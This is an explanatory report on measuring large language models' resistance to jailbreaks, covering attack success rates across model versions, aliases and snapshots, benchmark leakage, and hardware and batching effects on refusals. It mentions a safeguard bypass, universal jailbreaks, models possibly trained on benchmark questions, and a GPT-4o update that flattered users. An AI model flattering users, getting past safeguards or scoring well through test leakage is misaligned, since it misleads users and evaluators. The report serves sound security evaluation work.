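In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence directly measured how well three Anthropic models resist attack. Franco tested each model with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, trying every request with two kinds of automated attack, or 15,652 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five grader models, each from a different company, judged the answer harmful.

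The table gives the overall ASRs and those for five of the ten categories.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Ethical and social harm | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |

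The overall ASR halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, however, Fable 5.1 kept most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8. The ASR changed most in the narrowest categories. For requests about developing software exploits, it was 21.9% on Opus 4.8 and zero on both Fable models, while for psychological manipulation it reached 45.6% on Fable 5.1.

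On child safety, successes under one kind of attack fell from 76 on Fable 5 to 41 on Fable 5.1, while successes under the other kind rose from 1 to 34. The total therefore barely changed, from 77 to 75. Franco treats the fall under the first kind of attack as evidence that developers can repair a specific weakness. That is plausible, though the counts cannot show what Anthropic changed or why.

Fable 5 scores well partly because it returned many empty answers, which can never count as harmful. It gave a non-empty answer to 56.1% of the attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's filters may have caused some of the empty answers. Among answered attempts, the ASR is about 6.3% for Opus 4.8, 4.9% for Fable 5 and 10.7% for Fable 5.1. The order stays the same, but Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 shrinks. A buyer who cares only about whether harmful text reaches the user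 can use the original figures, since an attack that is blocked has still failed.

The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on how many of the five graders must vote that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 has the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the three models if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required. Fable 5 has the lowest ASR at every threshold.

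A more serious problem is that Fable 5.1 was tested some months after the others, with a newer model writing the attacks. A better attacker would raise the ASR even if the target had not changed. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success roughly evenly, but the increase was far larger for one kind of attack, and child safety improved under the other. This makes a real regression likely but does not prove one, because a new attacker could be much better at one kind of attack and worse at another. Franco therefore defends the direction of the change but not its exact size. Rerunning Fable 5 against the newer attacker would show how much of the increase came from the attacker.

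### Security of the code that models write

The security of the code that models generate has also improved overall but worsened in some cases. Code is secure in this sense if a model asked for ordinary software writes it without flaws that someone could later attack. A model could be good at this without being hard to jailbreak, or hard to jailbreak without being good at this.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 models, covering three successive versions of each of seven product families, including smaller, cheaper variants. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. One test checked whether the program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness.

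In every family, the newest version produced more code that was both working and secure than the first version did, but none came close to eliminating insecure code. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some weaknesses that had nearly disappeared in one version returned in a later one. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflows, in which the result of a calculation exceeds the largest number the program can store, but its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate among the newest models. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 most troublesome types of weakness.

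One of these regressions comes from a change in how the models write a text search. For a task that involved searching a text, earlier flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search for the user's words. The newest ones write code that treats the user's input as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. This more sophisticated solution is more flexible, but it also lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that together tie up the computer.

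Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend that vendors compare each version with its predecessor on each type of weakness, because an improved total can hide a regression in one type. Franco's figures support doing the same for each type of attack.

### Movement that nobody intended

A new model version might be less secure because the developer changed the training data or its own priorities. Chang and colleagues asked how much a model's weaknesses would change if the developer retrained it in the same way.

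The researchers took three models pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 base models, using the same training examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

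For every prompt, this gave the share of answers in which a model failed to refuse. Chang and colleagues correlated these shares between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts were relatively dangerous for both. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate, they corrected each correlation r for sampling noise by computing

r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistently each model's own answers reproduce its pattern of failures.

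| What the two models share | Average correlation | Chance that a reliable jailbreak on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A jailbreak prompt is "reliable" if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. Shuffling the safety examples barely changed which prompts were reliable. Repeating the pretraining changed this considerably, and switching to different data as well added little more. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data.

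Reusing the seed did not prevent this. When the team repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, the new models correlated at only 0.844 with the original and with each other. Tiny differences in how graphics chips carry out the same calculation had apparently compounded during training, leaving each model with a different set of weaknesses.

The team also replaced the safety data in post-training with examples from other public datasets, to check that the pattern did not depend on one dataset. The difference in correlation between model pairs from the same pretraining run and pairs from separate runs was 0.178 with the new data and 0.175 with the old, so the pretraining run mattered about as much with either set. But both models in each pair had the same safety data, so these figures do not measure how much one model's weaknesses change when its developer replaces that data.

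The total number of successful attacks varies less between models than which prompts succeed. As measured by the graders, a single model's average failure rate was typically 3.4 percentage points from the average for its dataset, so a gap of 5 points between two models trained in the same way would be unremarkable. The true variation is probably smaller, because the automated grader missed many refusals, which roughly doubled the measured failure rate. The most effective prompts also carried over fairly well, with the top 10% on one model working 93% as often on a model from another training run.

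All these models have about a billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than a commercial flagship, and they failed much more often than Claude or GPT models do. Nobody has repeated the experiment at commercial scale, where a single pretraining run is very expensive. Developers also rarely disclose whether a release comes from a new pretraining run or from more post-training of an old one. If it comes from more post-training, the 0.984 is the closer analogy, but only if the developer changes nothing except the order of the examples, and real releases change much more than that.

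### Evidence that newer models are safer

Good evidence also supports trusting newer versions. Huang and colleagues, who built the JailMeter grader, ran 11 published attack methods on four Llama and eight GPT models. Attack success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a family. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra also did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

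The JailMeter trend, however, applies to old attacks. Huang and colleagues prepared their attack prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini and sent the same prompts to every model. Newer models therefore faced published attacks that had already worked on earlier targets. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard because they expected providers to have blocked widely shared wordings. Developers may have lowered the ASR on a fixed set of attacks by dealing with those attacks, without making new ones harder to devise.

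In an earlier and broader survey, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with 19 attack methods and found no steady improvement. Newer models varied more in safety than older ones, and some Qwen3 models did worse than the Qwen2.5 models they replaced. This is compatible with the progress at OpenAI and Meta, which need not extend to every developer.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks (attacks that work reliably across one area) in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, or in their successors, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring about the strongest models, because the tests would have revealed a collapse in resistance to common attacks. They might have missed a smaller change, since the count was zero for both versions of each model. Franco found that the attack success rate on Fable 5 was half that on Opus 4.8, a difference that does not appear in FAR.AI's counts.

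Where FAR.AI's test found universal jailbreaks, the change between versions was mixed. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they produced a similar number or more on Grok 4.5.

### What a buyer can assume from a version number

A buyer can tell from a higher version number that the developer has released something different, but not whether security has improved or worsened, or by how much. In Franco's tests, the move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which had a new name and a new whole number, came with a fall of 3.0 percentage points, and the move from 5 to 5.1 came with a rise of 5.5 points.

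A buyer can reasonably expect attacks that have circulated for years to work less well on a new model from a developer with a strong record. That expectation does not extend to new attacks, or to the particular harm the buyer cares about. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the ASR rose from 1.7% to 13.5% in the category relevant to a bank worried about customers seeking help with fraud, and from 0.3% to 1.2% in the category relevant to a company selling a coding assistant.

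A new model may have weaknesses that the old one never had, so the buyer cannot assume that the attacks that broke the old model will find them all. The best of those attacks are probably still worth trying. The old score remains useful as a baseline if the buyer retests when upgrading, with the same attacks and the same grader.

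## Why a result depends on the date it was run

A security score can go out of date even if the buyer never upgrades. The provider may change the filters, settings or weights behind a model name. Attackers may find methods that nobody knew about when the testers chose their attacks. Later models may also be trained on published test questions and then do well on those questions without resisting other attacks any better.

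Rerunning the old test can reveal a change by the provider, but it misses new attacks. The result will also be too favourable if the model has trained on the test's questions.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a model name that the provider may point to newer versions. A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is meant to stay fixed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and the hosting company Together AI promise about these names. Four of the six document aliases, and Mistral warns that changes can affect alias users without notice. Four offer fixed names, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model behind a fixed name will stay the same. That promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. This is a serious gap for a security score because a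 filter can determine whether an attack succeeds.

A model's name can also stay in use after the model is replaced. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but nothing in the responses showed it. A company that had tested the older model could have kept using the same name without noticing that a different model was answering.

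### Whether anyone can find the tested system again

A security warning about ordinary software lists the affected versions, so users can check whether they have one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted AI models need an equivalent, which they call a stable reference.

Let r(i; c) be the configuration that a request to the name i reaches in circumstances c, such as a date, region or customer account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A security claim is usable, or "bound", only if the name is stable over all the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may have been true of the system tested, but a later reader cannot tell whether the name still refers to that system.

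Without a stable reference, a team that repeats a test and gets a different result cannot tell whether the original testers made a mistake, the two teams used different methods, or the provider changed the system. Regulators face the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, but according to Ristea and Mavroudis it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

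Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed identifier that any provider offered, the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI's API attached to each response. OpenAI describes this code as identifying the backend configuration that produced the response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 responses, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable). If a model name always led to the same configuration, all its responses should have had the same fingerprint.

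| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Even the steadiest snapshot had 37 fingerprints, and no fingerprint covered more than 18.8% of the responses for any name. Two randomly chosen responses under the same name would have had the same fingerprint less than a fifth of the time, because the chance of a match is the sum of the fingerprints' squared shares, which cannot exceed the largest share.

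Using a snapshot instead of an alias made little difference here. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. Switching to that snapshot would have protected a buyer from being redirected to a newer model later, but not from changes in the backend.

A changed fingerprint proves that the backend label changed, but it does not prove that the level of security did. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code covers, and a new one might reflect a software update that affects no answers. The measurement does show that buyers cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that they have the system someone else tested. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API does not include it. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest replacing it with cryptographic proof of the configuration or with outside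 tests of the model's behaviour.

### Changes to Fable 5 and GPT-4o

Claude Fable 5's safeguards changed within weeks of its launch on 9 June 2026. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had reversed a policy of secretly limiting the model's use for AI research. Secret limits are a particular problem for testers, who cannot include them in a list of test conditions without knowing they exist.

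A later change to Fable 5's safeguards mattered more for security. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of their report. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced its return on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Facchini's review of the documentation, the weights did not change.

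Scores from 10 June and 10 July would therefore come from the same weights behind different filters. FAR.AI tested four flagship models in June and July, so a reader needs the exact dates to know which filters were active when it recorded its zeros for Fable 5. The August update to the biology classifier changed the filters again.

Some changes are unintended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, someone using "GPT-4o" could have received answers from the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old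 one again.

This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update had generally done well in automated tests, but none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI does not report any change in resistance to attack. The episode shows that a provider can substantially change a model's behaviour by accident and that its own tests can miss the change.

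### Repeating a test under the same name

Facchini measured how a model's behaviour changed over 13 months, using 248,400 API calls. Each call asked a model to read a startup's pitch and decide whether to invest and how much. Within each experiment, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its original name, and OpenAI plans to shut it down in January 2027.

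In 2025, that model offered more money to founders from elite universities, by 0.47 standard deviations. In 2026, the difference was 0.37, although the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. A bias in favour of French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine measured effects showed a change that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). No single effect passed the strictest test, however, so the evidence for an overall change is stronger than for any individual one.

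When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite-university bias was 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026. This suggests the larger difference over the year was not just ordinary variation between runs. But Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or something around them, and had not saved the serving model name the API returned in 2025.

Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster, with its bias rising from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks while its name stayed the same. This change passed the strictest test. The second run sped up sharply partway through, which suggests that serving conditions had changed, though the cause is unknown.

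All these figures measure bias, not whether attacks became more or less likely to succeed. They do show that a measured property can change in size under the same model name, even when its direction stays the same.

Studies that repeat a security test on the same endpoint are hard to find, and the closest substitutes are limited. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model began refusing two veterinary questions during the study, although Anthropic's documentation says the model's name refers to a fixed snapshot. Many security tests measure refusals, but two questions from a study of moral judgement are very little evidence about attacks. One component of the model's measured bias also halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so an overall average could have hidden the change.

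*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change under the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. The study tested how the model responded over 20 turns to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. An earlier project had run such conversations in mid-August 2025, and when Kirgis and colleagues ran theirs in early October, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, behaved much the same both times, so the change of research team is less likely to explain the reversal. However, the simulated user was vulnerable, not hostile, and an alias is not guaranteed to point to a fixed model.

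### Separating a real change from noise

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so two runs may disagree even if the provider has changed nothing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that several earlier studies, including Kirgis and colleagues', do not state how small a change they could have detected. To address this, Kaplan starts with a null test, sampling the same unchanged model twice. The difference between the two samples should be close to zero, and its size shows how much noise to expect in later comparisons.

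The noise in a repeated ASR depends on how many prompts switch between success and failure. Suppose that b prompts succeed only in the first run and c only in the second. For n prompts that succeed or fail independently, the difference in ASR and its approximate standard error when nothing has changed are:

difference = (b − c)/n, standard error = √(b + c)/n

In Cisco's test of GPT-5.4, 55 of 2,006 single-turn prompts succeeded. The number of prompts that would change outcome on a repeat run depends heavily on how those successes arose. If every prompt has a 2.74% chance of success, about 107 will change outcome between the two runs, and 95% of repeat runs will score within about 1.0 pp of the first. If the same 55 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, none will change, so even a small difference in the score would indicate that something in the system or the grading had changed.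 Running the test twice on the same day would show which case is closer to the truth.

Kaplan also uses the same grader for both runs, so that the grader's consistent errors cancel out, and scores each kind of behaviour separately. When Kaplan trained two small models on harmful medical advice to shift their behaviour, the shift was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed it.

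### Attacks that appear after the test

A fixed test contains only the attacks that its makers knew about and chose to include. Within three days of Fable 5's launch, the US government knew of Amazon's method for bypassing the model's safeguards. An earlier test without that method would have given the model the same ASR before and after the discovery, even though an attacker who knew the method had one more way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws, but a more serious discovery would not change an old score either.

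Old attacks also tend to work less well on newer models, as Huang and colleagues found. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sometimes could not reproduce the attack success rates that earlier papers had reported. They give several possible reasons, including that newer models are less susceptible, that the papers defined success differently, and that some attacks had been tuned to one model.

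To estimate current risk, testers need to add current attacks and report the results from those attacks separately, so that readers don't mistake a harder test for a weaker model.

### Why the two MLCommons gaps do not show progress

The MLCommons benchmark illustrates how easily two dated results can look like a trend. MLCommons, the organization behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. It sent each request once in plain form and again in disguised forms, using known jailbreak methods. The difference between the two rates of unsafe answers is the "resilience gap":

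resilience gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate for plain requests

For version 1.0, published in 2026, the rates were 18.65% and 11.08%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Version 0.5 reported a gap of 19.8 percentage points for text models. Someone who compared only these two gaps might conclude that jailbreaks had become much less effective.

Maple and colleagues warn against this conclusion because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and graders. In version 1.0, the three models with at most 31 billion parameters had an average gap of about 21 percentage points, close to the old result. If the overall average of 7.57 points weights all eight models equally, the five larger models must have averaged about −0.5 points.

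The mix of models therefore has a large effect on the total. MLCommons had selected ten models, but two dropped out when Together AI changed which models it hosted. If both had stayed in and been small models with the same 21-point average, the overall gap would have been about 10 pp, even with the other eight unchanged.

Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have failed to decode their answers. Of these, only recognizing a jailbreak is a real defence, and it may not work against a new disguise.

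The grader adds further uncertainty. In checks against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates cannot be used to correct the result because they cannot apply to the whole benchmark. If the grader had flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout, it would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% it reported under attack. Version 0.5 also used a different grader, so nobody can tell how much of the 12-point drop came from grading. To measure progress, MLCommons would have to run old and new models through the same test with the same grader.

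### Test questions that reach the training data

Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers check it, but developers may then train on its questions, either deliberately or by collecting them with other text. A model that has learned to refuse those particular requests will get a lower attack success rate, even if slightly reworded versions still work. Publication cannot affect a model whose training has already ended, so the training date matters as well as the test date.

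MLCommons took its 264 requests from AILuminate's public practice set of about 12,000 prompts but kept the jailbreak versions secret. A model trained to refuse the plain requests would give fewer unsafe answers to them, which could widen the resilience gap and make the model look more fragile under attack. If the jailbreak versions leaked, training on them would narrow the gap.

MLCommons plans to switch to AILuminate's private prompts in a later release. That would make leaks less likely, but buyers could not rerun the exact test months later to see whether a result still holds. MLCommons offers authorized auditors and researchers controlled access to its materials, which only partly solves this problem.

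Benchmarks of hacking skill can become outdated quickly. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, says that its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. By late 2025 the company considered these benchmarks saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high to be distinguished from one another. Stanford's 2026 AI Index similarly reports that tests meant to remain difficult for years now saturate in months.

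These benchmarks measure hacking skill, but a test of resistance to attack can also stop being useful for comparing strong models when all their scores are close to zero, as in FAR.AI's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

High scores can also be a sign of leaked questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, suggests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. They may also have built better models. Cisco and Armadin both have a commercial interest in doubts about public tests, but the concern about leaks is reasonable.

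Testers can look for signs that a model trained on a benchmark's published questions by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results. Suppose a model's ASR is 1% on the published questions and 8% on the new ones. The model may have trained on the published set, or the new questions may be more effective attacks. Testers can help separate these explanations by running both sets on an older model that finished training before the benchmark came out. If the older model's ASR is about the same on both sets, the new questions are probably not much more effective, and training on the published set becomes the more likely explanation for the newer model's 1%.

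## How hardware and batching alter a model's answers

A tester and a buyer can run the same weights with the same prompt and settings and still get different text. This happens even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The usual cause is rounding, which very often changes the wording of answers but affects benchmark scores much less. In the small models that researchers have tested, it rarely changes a refusal.

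### Why the order of addition matters

A language model computes each token from very long sums, and computers keep only a limited number of digits for each number in them. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. The number 257 lies halfway between two of these, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

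(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Formats with more digits make the error smaller without removing it. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 24.

The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work among a chip's cores. With a large batch (a group of requests that the hardware processes together), each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. A busy server forms larger batches than a quiet one, so the answer to one customer's request can depend on how many other people are using the service,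 even though no information passes between the requests.

When the company repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU (the type of chip that runs most models), the results matched to the last bit. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would give the same answers again, but a single customer has no control over the other requests.

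Different chips also add numbers in different orders, because the software picks different kernels for them (small programs that each carry out one step of the calculation, such as a matrix multiplication). In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 typical multiplications. The circuits that multiply matrices also round differently from one generation of GPU to the next.

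### From a rounding error to a different answer

At each step, the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A tiny error doesn't matter when one token is far ahead, but it can reverse the order of two that are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the model preferred "know" (49.75%) to "have" (43.91%) in one run, but "have" (46.65%) to "know" (46.64%) in another. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a swap can also change the tokens that follow.

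Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", with further differences appearing later.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often such near-ties occur. They express the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens in nats, where a gap of 0.1 means that the first token is about 10% more probable than the second. About 1% of tokens had a gap of 0.1 nats or less. Moving the model to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats under BF16. The two tokens swap ranks when the shift favors the second token and is larger than the gap.

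The chance of at least one swap grows with the length of the answer. The measurements imply a chance of very roughly 0.3% per token, so an answer of 10 tokens would change about 3% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 95% of the time. The team's tests of three models on four benchmarks agree with this. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of the problems got different text on at least one pair of GPU types.

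Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by changes in the prompt. The standard prompt format of Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model a slightly different prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could produce apparent GPU differences of up to 37.6%, and they held the date constant for their reported results.

### When a refusal could flip

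A model's first few tokens, such as "I can't" or "Sure", often determine whether it refuses. Suppose the first token can only begin a refusal or a harmful answer. If the refusal has a probability of 99%, the gap between the two tokens' scores is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. That is more than 70 times the median shift between GPU types, so rounding will almost never reverse it. If the refusal has a probability of 51%, the gap is only 0.04 nats, and a different GPU could easily produce the harmful answer.

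Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Rounding noticeably changed token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly changed those near 0 or 1. The reason lies in how models turn scores into probabilities. With two candidates, a small shift δ in the gap changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p)δ

A shift of 0.06 nats moves a probability of 50% by 1.5 percentage points (pp), but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 pp. This calculation matters when the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as it does in most products. A borderline refusal then becomes slightly more or less likely on different hardware, and these small changes should partly cancel out over many prompts.

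Most of the word changes caused by hardware and batching replace one harmless word with another, so the text can change in most answers while the refusals stay the same. The outcome may change more often for jailbreaks than for plain harmful requests, because a partly successful attack leaves the model near the boundary between refusing and complying. It may also change more often in models that reason at length before answering, since their reasoning can diverge long before they refuse or comply.

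### How much test scores move

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. All the runs used greedy decoding, so ideally each model would have scored the same in every setting. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings under BF16, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

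| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The paper's main result, that accuracy varies by up to 9%, comes from the standard deviation of 9.15 points in the first row. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. The same model's score varied by less than 2 points on the two other tests. The standard deviation of its answer length on AIME was about 9,000 tokens, compared with about 100 to 200 for the two models that do not reason at length.

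Under FP32, the variation of 9.15 fell to zero. Averaging 64 randomly sampled answers per problem under BF16 reduced the variation to 0.37 points across six settings. Hardware should likewise affect an attack success rate (ASR) much more when a test uses a few dozen prompts with one answer each than when it uses thousands of prompts or many answers per prompt.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), of the German information security centre CISPA, found even smaller effects. Their paper, *The Silent Hyperparameter*, mainly compares inference engines, which changed some scores by more than 10 points, but it also repeats one test, GSM8K, on a second type of GPU. GSM8K contains 1,319 school mathematics problems. On the reference engine, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.23% on an H100 and 83.93% on an L40, a net difference of four problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% and 78.01%, a net difference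 of six. Raising the batch size from one to four on the H100 changed these scores by at most 0.23 points.

The CISPA team used FP16, which rounds less coarsely than BF16, so its results may understate the effect for a buyer who runs BF16. The differences of four and six problems are also net figures, so the number of problems whose outcome changed may be higher.

No batch size is clearly the most stable. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs and found that token probabilities varied more with smaller batches. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches when they reran the same prompts on a single GPU alongside changing sets of other requests. The results need not conflict, because the two experiments changed different conditions.

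### Batching and refusals

All these scores measure skill. The most direct evidence on security is *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which combines four experiments on whether batching changes refusals.

In the first experiment, Kadadekar, an independent researcher, sent the same prompts to three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, both alone and in batches of up to 32, with greedy decoding. The safety prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite social bias. The capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. An automatic scorer labelled each of the 31,410 answers, for example as a refusal or as compliance. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels, which suggested that refusals were especially fragile.

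Kadadekar then read 63 of the answers scored as changed and found that only 17 had really changed. In most of the others, the scorer had misread a reworded refusal. This correction reduces the rate for safety labels to about 0.16%, a figure that depends on one reviewer's judgement.

If 0.16% of the answers flipped in Cisco's single-turn test of GPT-5.4, about 3 of the 2,006 prompts would change outcome. Even if every flip were from refusal to compliance, the attack success rate would rise by 0.16 percentage points, well within the margin of about 0.7 points that chance alone produces.

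The second experiment extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 answers. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not generally damage safety more than capability. Answers changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance, the dangerous direction, 81 times. A model's type of safety training did not predict how fragile its refusals were. How often batching changed the model's text at all was a better predictor (a correlation of 0.91), and a buyer can measure this without harmful prompts.

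The rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. If all the changes in the model with the highest rate went in the dangerous direction, they would add 2.39 percentage points to its ASR, almost as much as GPT-5.4's entire score of 2.74%. But these rates are based on automatic labels, and hand checking in the first experiment had eliminated nearly three quarters of the changes it covered.

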